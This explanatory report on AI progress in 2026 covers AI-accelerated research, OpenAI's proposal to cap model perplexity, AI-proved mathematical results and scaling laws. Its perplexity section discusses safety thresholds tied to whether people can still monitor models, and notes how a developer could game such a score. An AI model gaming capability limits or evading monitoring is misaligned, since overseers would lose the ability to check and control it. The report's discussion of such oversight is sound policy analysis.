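A Russian article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the figures behind that conclusion. AI writes more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but staff left only 11.9 percent of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5 percent in April. If the laboratory's work consisted only of making those changes, and agents did their share instantly, the pace would rise by less than 14 percent. Google DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an index of 92 tests. The index has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 1, compared with 0.091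 before, but the difference is not statistically significant. Argon is above the trend, which the company attributes to more investment and computing power. The company's assessment also drew on a survey of 12 senior staff, a small sample for a laboratory of that size.

On November 30, Kavukcuoglu gave a different account in an interview described in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He credited the laboratory's faster progress to advances in recursive self-improvement. Google had released three more versions of Gemini 4 by then, so the situation may have changed. But Mint's article includes no measurement of the effect, and the October report is more careful evidence than an executive's explanation of why the company is catching up.

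By OpenAI's own figures, AI progress appears to have accelerated modestly. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on an internal capability index since August 2025, while Epoch AI measured a gain of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 percent higher, but the two indexes combine different tests.

The largest estimate comes from outside OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR investigated Anthropic's research with unusual access to internal data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic removed the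 bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders cannot check this finding.

AI companies have also been spending much more, which complicates all these comparisons. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that the growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. A laboratory could isolate the effect of agents by giving them to only some teams and the same number of chips to all, but few researchers would want to work without agents. When OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. The headcount answer implies a belief that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, since six people with agents would be worth ten without. But the programmers METR studied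 in early 2025 believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so such answers are better evidence of how much people value the tools than of how much faster they work.

### Who has the ideas?

If agents take over most of the coding, the pace of research will depend more on who decides what to try. At OpenAI, this is still mostly people. According to Infobae, researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a person, although models helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had contributed key insights. Another had the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the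 ideas they named.

OpenAI nevertheless rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, and it is the first model with that rating that the company has released to customers, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model meets that threshold if it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers to make nearly the same comparison, and 27 preferred its newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Mid-career engineers are useful colleagues, but they do not usually set a laboratory's direction.

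In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models also did worse than human researchers at judging pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, while another human researcher would agree with them on an estimated 77 percent. Random guessing would reach at least 60 percent about one time in 25.

A proposal has no result yet, so Baig and colleagues could only compare the models' opinions with those of experts, who might be wrong. By contrast, the result of a small experiment soon shows whether it was a good choice. A low score on TASTE is therefore a better reason not to use models to choose next year's projects than not to let them plan a week of experiments.

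### Perplexity

OpenAI's other internal measure concerns the model, not the work that people do with it. For years the company has tracked how well each pretrained network predicts text that it kept out of the training data. The measure is called perplexity:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on through all n tokens. Suppose a sentence has four words, each a single token, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A model that gave every word in the sentence a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

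OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of this number, which is the average penalty that pretraining is designed to reduce. In the example, it is about 1.39. Pachocki published the company's figures on November 22 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and linked them to what its models could do.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
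| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | a later model: groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | future models: further abilities, as yet unknown |

The scores fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI has helped design the most recent models. He thinks AI could make many discoveries about pretraining in quick succession as early as 2027. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up, so he wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on the conditions they must meet before exceeding it. One possible condition is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their reasoning.

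OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy on November 30, in Altman and Brockman's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and consider it, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds. To pass the first one, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

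### Would perplexity work as a limit?

Companies cannot compare their perplexity scores directly because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a sixteen-character sentence a total probability of 1/256. If one company's software splits the sentence into four tokens, its model's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. If the other company's software splits it into eight tokens, its model's perplexity is the eighth root, or 2. The second model appears better, although both predicted the sentence equally well. The essay *the weighted perplexity benchmark tokenizer normalized* describes the usual remedy of dividing by the length of the original text instead of the number of tokens. A probability of 1/256 corresponds to 8 bits, so both models then score half a bit per character.

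OpenAI's published perplexity figures may not be comparable even across its own models. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports a concern that the figures do not correct for the change.

The score also depends on the choice of text. OpenAI's main test set is its own internal codebase, so the score measures how well a model predicts OpenAI's software. Pachocki concedes that this would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark with 546 separate domains because a single held-out collection mixes different kinds of language into one number. A model that is excellent at predicting medical or Chinese text could get a mediocre score on OpenAI's codebase.

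Companies could overcome these practical obstacles. Microsoft already uses OpenAI's tokenizer, and with permission it ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test set. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the network behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called this access a special case and suggested measuring per byte in future. A neutral body could hold a private collection of varied text and test every company's model on it.

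A limit would also give a company close to the threshold a reason to keep its score high, whereas companies now try to lower it. The company could leave most code out of pretraining and teach the model programming later. The model would then look weak on the test, but the finished product might still write excellent software.

A more serious weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity does not capture what happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason at length without making it any better at predicting the next token of ordinary text. thezvi observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time OpenAI developed its reasoning models, which brought large gains in mathematics. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have permitted most of that progress but restrained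 GPT-4.5, a much larger model that was less capable at mathematics than the reasoning models of its time.

Perplexity still has an advantage over the limits on computing power that some governments have used. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips, and perplexity, unlike a cap on chips, takes these improvements into account. It also stays useful for longer than benchmarks do, because any model can be compared on how well it predicts the same text, whereas benchmarks that challenged GPT-3 were useless by the time of GPT-4. Perplexity must have a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly, but its level is unknown. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that floor, so the thresholds would have to be closer together.

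Nobody has shown how to choose the score limit. Pachocki matched scores to abilities only after the models existed, and writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Developers might reach a limit of 0.70 before they build a dangerous model or just after. Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

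## Do new mathematical and scientific results show general intelligence?

In 2026, AI systems solved many problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. These results show that AI can produce new knowledge, and a single OpenAI model has done so in most branches of mathematics. The results are weaker evidence of general intelligence, because people chose the problems and mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. Much less evidence comes from experimental science.

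### Why both companies look for discoveries

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both treat discovery as a sign of AGI, since a system cannot copy a discovery from its training data. According to Infobae, Altman told TIME that he expected Astra to be OpenAI's first model to invent new things in a way that matters, an ability he considers especially close to AGI. OpenAI's five stages also include one for "Innovators".

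Hassabis said in a talk at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026), that he had been waiting for an AI system to produce something novel before using AI for science. He saw the first sign in a 2016 match, when AlphaGo played strategies that professionals had not found in centuries of Go. DeepMind began work on AlphaFold as soon as the team got home from the match.

Hassabis thinks there are higher levels of creativity than this. In his interview with Manyika, he asks whether a system could invent a game as elegant as Go, rather than a new strategy for playing it. In mathematics, he thinks coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than solving a difficult problem.

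He also proposes a test, now often called the Einstein test. Developers would train a system on knowledge up to 1910 and see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that current systems would clearly fail. (Some accounts give 1911 as the cutoff, which Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026) traces to a different interview, in Bangalore.)

The exact cutoff year matters because Einstein built general relativity in steps. By 1910 he had published special relativity and the idea that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. In 1911 he calculated how far the sun's gravity should bend starlight. Testers would have to remove every later text from the training data, and far less text survives from before 1910 than current models train on. They would also have to avoid prompts that identify the problem for the model, such as a request for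 a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity, because identifying that problem was part of Einstein's work.

Nearly every physicist alive in 1910 would have failed this test, although they all had general intelligence. The test fits Hassabis's strict definition of AGI, but not Legg's "minimal AGI". Even if a system passed, Hassabis would want several examples of such creativity before considering it a candidate for AGI, and then an exhaustive search for weaknesses.

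### From AlphaProof to Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with the kind of reinforcement learning used in AlphaZero. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so a valid proof could serve as a reward, like a win at chess. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. But people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the system needed days for some of them, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. A year later Gemini Deep Think, a general model, solved five of that year's six problems within the contestants' time limit.

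Unlike Olympiad problems, open problems have no known solution, and AI systems still could not solve most of them in January 2026. That month, a Gemini-based agent called Aletheia tried about 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Only 13 of its attempts led to anything useful, and most of those were solutions it had found in older papers.

Gemini 4 has done much better. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports that researchers at Google Research and in Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove the three-dimensional case of a 1957 conjecture. In three dimensions, the conjecture is that any solid shape without dents or holes can be covered by eight slightly smaller copies of itself. A cube needs all eight, because no smaller copy can cover two of its corners. Carbon found the proof with minimal human help, and another system built on the same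 model wrote it out in Lean.

Google Research has also built a system called Cogentic on Gemini 4. Леви explains in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* that a fast method for splitting large numbers into their prime factors already existed, but nobody had proved that it would be fast for every number. Cogentic produced a method that is just as fast and has such a proof. The new method does not break the ciphers that rely on factoring being hard.

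### How OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI's system constructed an example proving that a fluid's speed can become infinite. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* describes a fluid that is at rest until a smooth outside force sets it moving. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis. The core shrinks and spins ever faster, although the fluid's total energy stays finite. Because the force remains smooth throughout, the infinite speed comes from the fluid's own motion and not from an infinitely hard push.

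According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI began work on September 1, 2026, after hearing rumours that two researchers had solved a related problem. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. OpenAI then ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, equivalent to roughly a century of running time for a single agent. These agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another model took 17 hours to translate the result into Lean.

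The two researchers were Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI acknowledges that they were first to solve a related problem about the Euler equations. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Buckmaster suggested OpenAI's model might also have drawn on his unpublished work, and that the company denies this. If he were right, the proof would still be correct, but the agents would have had less to discover for themselves.

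### Hundreds of problems at once

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent, so it fully solved about 6 percent of the roughly 4,000. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, most of the results came from a single standard prompt.

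Three weeks later OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind much of theoretical computer science, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can be given values that meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster algorithms, but every extra variable still multiplied the worst-case time by a fixed factor, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm could avoid this.

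OpenAI's result shows that one can. The number of steps is still 2 raised to a power, but that power grows more slowly than n. If it grew like the square root of n, for example, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That is still far too many steps to be practical. The more famous question of whether P equals NP remains open.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and an internal Claude model found the central algorithm without human input. Many researchers had built on the hypothesis, so these systems did more than prove something experts already expected to be true.

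### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest comparison is a result from Anthropic, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude and released on November 20. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below x can differ from a standard estimate. OpenAI's October release had included a partial result that limits this error to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis limits it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, those limits are about 100 trillion and about 100 million.

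Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations that maintain Lean and its library of proofs declared "full confidence" in it the next day (Singal, 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*). Others have since cut it to 76,000 lines, but mathematicians are still working out how to turn it into an argument that people can read.

The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of very capable AI, according to thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. That makes it harder for sceptics to say, as they could of earlier results, that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it.

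Open problems are also being resolved faster than before. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

### How much people helped

Human guidance varied a great deal from case to case.

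| Result | What people contributed |
|---|---|
| Olympiad problems (AlphaProof, 2024) | translated the problems into Lean |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | chose the problem and had the agents try an easier one first |
| 372 open problems (OpenAI) | chose the problems and wrote a mostly standard prompt |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (Anthropic) | nothing toward the central algorithm |
| Covering a solid with eight copies (Gemini 4 Carbon) | minimal help |
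| Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) | chose which ideas to combine and where to apply them |

The Riemann proof is the most famous of these results, but the less spectacular October release is better evidence of what a model can do alone. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods that had worked together in a simpler setting, and that he found the right place to try them. By his account, Claude then went far ahead of him, with suggestions he found astonishing. For the October release, nobody steered the model toward a particular method for each problem.

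### What automatic checking explains

Mathematics suits current AI because a computer can check a proof. Besides supplying rewards for training, this helps when a system searches for an answer, because a method that rarely works is good enough if the system can recognise success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

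If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 5,000 independent attempts have an over 99 percent chance of producing at least one solution. A mathematician with a proof checker can throw away the failures and keep the proof. A company that asked for 5,000 business strategies and got five good ones would have no such way to find them. Success in mathematics may therefore be weak evidence of ability in work where nobody can check the answer quickly.

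This explains less of the October release than of Navier–Stokes, because three hours of computing is too short for a vast search. Only 42 percent of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics. So the model was evidently quite good at judging its own arguments without a formal checker, though mathematicians had spent only four days looking for mistakes by then.

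Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers have their AI agents work on open problems, had recorded 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that some of these solutions are valid proofs of wrongly translated questions. The risk of such an error is small for the best-known results. For example, the statement of OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is only nine lines long and uses the library's standard definitions.

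### Solving problems and posing them

In all these cases, people had posed the problem. The Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov told Nakanune.ru that it is still unknown whether AI can formulate scientific problems on its own. thezvi accepts that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, but expects that to change fairly soon.

Training a model to pose good problems is hard because no program can score how good a question is. A computer can easily produce a million statements about prime numbers that nobody has proved or disproved, and almost all of them will be worthless. Mathematicians recognised the importance of Riemann's conjecture gradually, as they found how many other results depended on it. A developer might have to wait decades to find out whether a model deserved a reward for a conjecture like that.

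Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that new conjectures mostly come from struggling with old ones. A similar worry led 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, to publish an open letter after the Navier–Stokes proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), they warned that companies using open problems as benchmarks could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter.

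Still, solving and posing problems are not sharply distinct, because a long proof requires a system to invent many smaller questions and drop the ones that don't help. Claude must have done some of this to get from Alpöge's plan to a finished proof. The results do not show a system deciding, without being given a goal, that a question is worth years of other people's attention.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is impatient with people who keep raising the standard for AI. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that even sceptical colleagues would once have agreed to start worrying when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. His complaint is fair against anyone who said that only a general intelligence could solve one. It does not apply to Hassabis because, months before OpenAI's proof, he had already distinguished solving a conjecture from proposing one.

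### Is breadth across mathematics enough?

The best argument for generality is the range of the results. OpenAI's October results came from one model and span algebra, geometry, probability and logic, whereas AlphaFold could only predict the structures of molecules.

Some of the proofs also connect distant fields. The mathematician Roman Sauer had developed a trick for replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding it in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model had applied his trick to problems where he had not, and carrying an idea into an unfamiliar setting is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

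In August, Schneier (2026) took a less generous view in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*. He divided AI's results into counterexamples, which disprove a claim with a case where it fails, and new applications of known techniques. A later count by djbinder weakens the point about counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, they make up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results people obtained over the past decade.

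The second half is harder to settle, because most human mathematics also combines known techniques. The AI researcher Amnon Shashua thinks Claude has done more than that. In November it proved a 1979 conjecture of Leslie Valiant about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. In the Globes article *Approaching super-intelligence*, Shashua said that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools it used. He runs a company that uses AI to solve such problems, so he has an interest in the claim.

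But a system that solves problems across many fields of mathematics is still doing one kind of work. Problems in logic and geometry both start with a precise written statement and end in an argument that is either valid or not. Neither requires a system to learn from months of experience, read a customer's mood or look carefully at a picture. Leading models could already do research mathematics when Kelly and colleagues found that they made mistakes counting coffee mugs. OpenAI also has not said which of the other 3,600 or so problems its model failed to solve. If most of the failures were in a few fields, the model's ability would be more uneven than the list of successes suggests.

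### Experimental science

A system that could also make discoveries in chemistry, biology and physics would be much stronger evidence of generality, because laboratory results cannot be checked by logic alone. General relativity, for example, needed evidence from observation. It explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers confirmed its prediction about starlight by observing an eclipse in 1919.

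So far the evidence is thin. Defector's article mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens trying unsuccessfully to develop a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Even if the attempt had produced such a theory, physicists would have needed experiments to distinguish it from other mathematically sound theories.

AlphaFold remains the best example of AI solving a major scientific problem, and it worked because the problem had some of the advantages of mathematics. Hassabis looks for three things in a problem: a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Protein folding had all three, including about 150,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades. Many scientific questions have no such collection of known answers. In June 2026 Hassabis said there were too few successes of this kind and that there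 should be "20 AlphaFolds".

One case from 2025 comes closer to the Einstein test. Google gave its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini agents that propose hypotheses, a question about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top suggestion matched what a team at Imperial College London had found in the laboratory but not yet published. However, the team had posed the question, and one of its earlier papers contained an important part of the answer. Anyone running the Einstein test would likewise struggle to decide how much of relativity was already in the literature in 1910.

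## Can larger models and more training reach general intelligence?

More computing power was still improving AI systems in late 2026, and nobody has found the point at which it stops helping, but it remains unclear whether it leads to general intelligence. Skills that a program can score have improved faster than skills that take judgement, as OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges. The main disagreement is over whether the slower skills will catch up without a fundamentally new idea.

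### Why OpenAI expects scaling to work

Pachocki argues in *An Alien Mind* that over any period of several years since 2017, AI has become more intelligent as researchers trained it on larger computers. He accepts that new algorithms mattered but sees them "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling", because researchers tend to make progress on them where they have a lot of computing power. Reasoning models fit this account, since reinforcement learning drew out an ability that pretrained networks already had. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring further jumps at least as large as those since 2023 if development continues on its current path.

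Brockman went further in April 2026, telling Kantrowitz that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the debate over how far text models can go, and that they can reach AGI. By text models he meant the whole GPT family, including its speech and image generation. He thinks deep learning works because a network that predicts data well has to learn the rules that produced the data, and can then apply those rules in new situations. His evidence was thin for such a firm conclusion: a physicist had given a model a problem he had been working on for some time and got a solution 12 hours later, and OpenAI correctly expected much better models that year.

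OpenAI's former research head, Bob McGrew, had taken a similar position a year earlier in an interview that Sequoia Capital published as *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He thought more computing power, more data and more efficient algorithms could still improve reasoning models a lot.

Pachocki's claim is more modest than Brockman's. He writes that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. Someone who holds this view can accept that scaling may leave some weaknesses for years. A system with those weaknesses could still meet OpenAI's definition of AGI if few jobs depend on the missing abilities, but it would not meet Google DeepMind's.

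### What scaling laws predict

Confidence in pretraining rests largely on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to past training runs and use to predict a network's loss. The loss is the average penalty that pretraining tries to reduce, or the logarithm of perplexity. The best-known formula dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 networks of different sizes on different amounts of text:

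L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the extra loss from too small a network, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. The other letters are constants.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the published formula did not fit it well. The program that chose the constants had stopped too early, and rounding made the error worse. Their corrected version is:

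L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the second term is about 0.081 and the third about 0.075, which brings the total loss to about 1.97. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 21 percent, to 0.064, and leaves the third unchanged. The loss falls by 0.017, or just under 1 percent. Another doubling lowers it by only 0.014. Extra parameters alone can never lower the loss by more than 0.081, the full size of the second term, because they don't reduce the loss that comes from limited training text.

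Developers therefore have to increase both the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training text (D). The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so doubling both takes four times as much, and it lowers Chinchilla's loss by 1.7 percent. Halving the two terms of the loss that scaling can reduce takes about 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as much text, or about 49 times the computing power.

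A small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability, so these returns may be better than they look. For example, GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's internal test text was only 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, though that figure is on a different scale from the formula's. The formula also predicts only the loss, not which abilities will appear or whether general intelligence will be among them.

Earlier research had advised developers to put most of any extra computing power into larger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues used their findings to train a better model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computing power as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. They gave Chinchilla a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained it on four times as much text. On an exam covering 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher scored 60.

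The resulting rule of thumb was about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. But a company with millions of users also has to pay for every answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now exceed this ratio because a smaller network trained for longer is cheaper to run.

The formula is less reliable far beyond the data it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small training runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 50 times the computing power. The predictions became worse as the difference in computing power grew. Loss has fallen with scale for years, but the exact curve is a weak basis for predicting the loss of a model a hundred times larger than any before it.

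### Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since o1, developers have also been able to use computing power to do more reinforcement learning or to let the finished model reason for longer on each question. Neither appears to follow the same curve as pretraining.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that an S-shaped curve best describes the share of problems a model solves as reinforcement learning increases. In simplified form:

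pass rate = ceiling ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ computing power)^steepness)

If the ceiling is 80 percent, the midpoint is 10,000 hours of chip time and the steepness is 1, the model solves 40 percent of the problems after 10,000 hours, 73 percent after 100,000 hours and 79 percent after a million. The first tenfold increase in chip time adds 33 points, and the second adds only six.

Success rates on a fixed set of problems must level off as they approach 100 percent, but developers can start a new curve by moving to harder problems. A more important limitation is that the researchers measured success on problems similar to those in training. Their curve shows how quickly a model masters one kind of task, but not how much that helps it with other kinds.

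The philosopher Toby Ord is pessimistic about the cost of improving models through reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare this method with letting models reason for longer. He found that matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning would typically take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases at first because they were spending so little. Multiplying by 10,000 turns a $100,000 training run into a $1 billion one, but it turns a $100 million run into a $1 trillion one. Ord concluded that most further gains in these models would have to come from longer reasoning, which customers pay for every time they use the model.

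Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation partly because the model learns so little from each attempt. In pretraining, the network gets a correction from every token of text. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may write tens of thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether its answer was right. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than in pretraining. That information may still be unusually valuable, since it concerns whether the model can do the task.

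In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so an answer that needs a lot of expensive reasoning this year may soon be cheap. It also noted that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Ord's ratio of 10,000 to 100 is therefore better treated as a rough description of OpenAI's early reasoning models than as a law.

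Later evidence also weakens the claim that further gains depend mostly on longer reasoning. Pachocki reports that better pretraining has made OpenAI's newest models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each kind of scaling contributed, because a new model usually combines better pretraining, more reinforcement learning and more time to think.

### Why Sutskever and Marcus think something is missing

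Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist before Pachocki. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company he set up to pursue different ideas. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he argued that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations.

He began by asking why models did very well on difficult tests but had much less effect on the economy than their scores suggested. For example, when a programmer asked a model to fix a bug, it might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

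Sutskever compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solving every known problem and memorising every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He said AI models resemble the first because developers train them on every competition problem they can find, then generate more. He suspected that companies also choose training material by looking at the tests they want to do well on, without intending to cheat, which would raise test scores more than usefulness.

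Sutskever accepted that evolution explains why people seem to learn to see and walk quickly, since both mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. It explains less well how people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Models already knew more of both than the average person, but he thought people were still better at learning them. He concluded that people have a better way of learning, and that researchers could in principle find it. He said he had ideas about how, but would not discuss them publicly.

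He therefore thought AI was returning to an "age of research". From 2020 to 2025, companies had a recipe that reliably turned money into better models, so nearly all of them followed it, and there were more companies than ideas. He said a system a hundred times larger would be different but would not transform everything. According to Chinchilla's formula, giving that model ten times the parameters and ten times the text would lower its loss by about 4 percent, though nobody can convert that figure into abilities.

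According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing. He expected a system that could learn as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years.

Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, has made a related argument for decades: neural networks are fairly reliable on cases close to their training data and much less so on unfamiliar ones. Training on more data covers more cases, but new ones keep arising. A payroll system might handle thousands of ordinary disputes correctly and then make an absurd mistake about an employee who changed countries, currencies and job titles in the same month. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic. Sutskever has more faith in neural networks and is looking for a better way to train them.

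### What AI researchers thought in 2025

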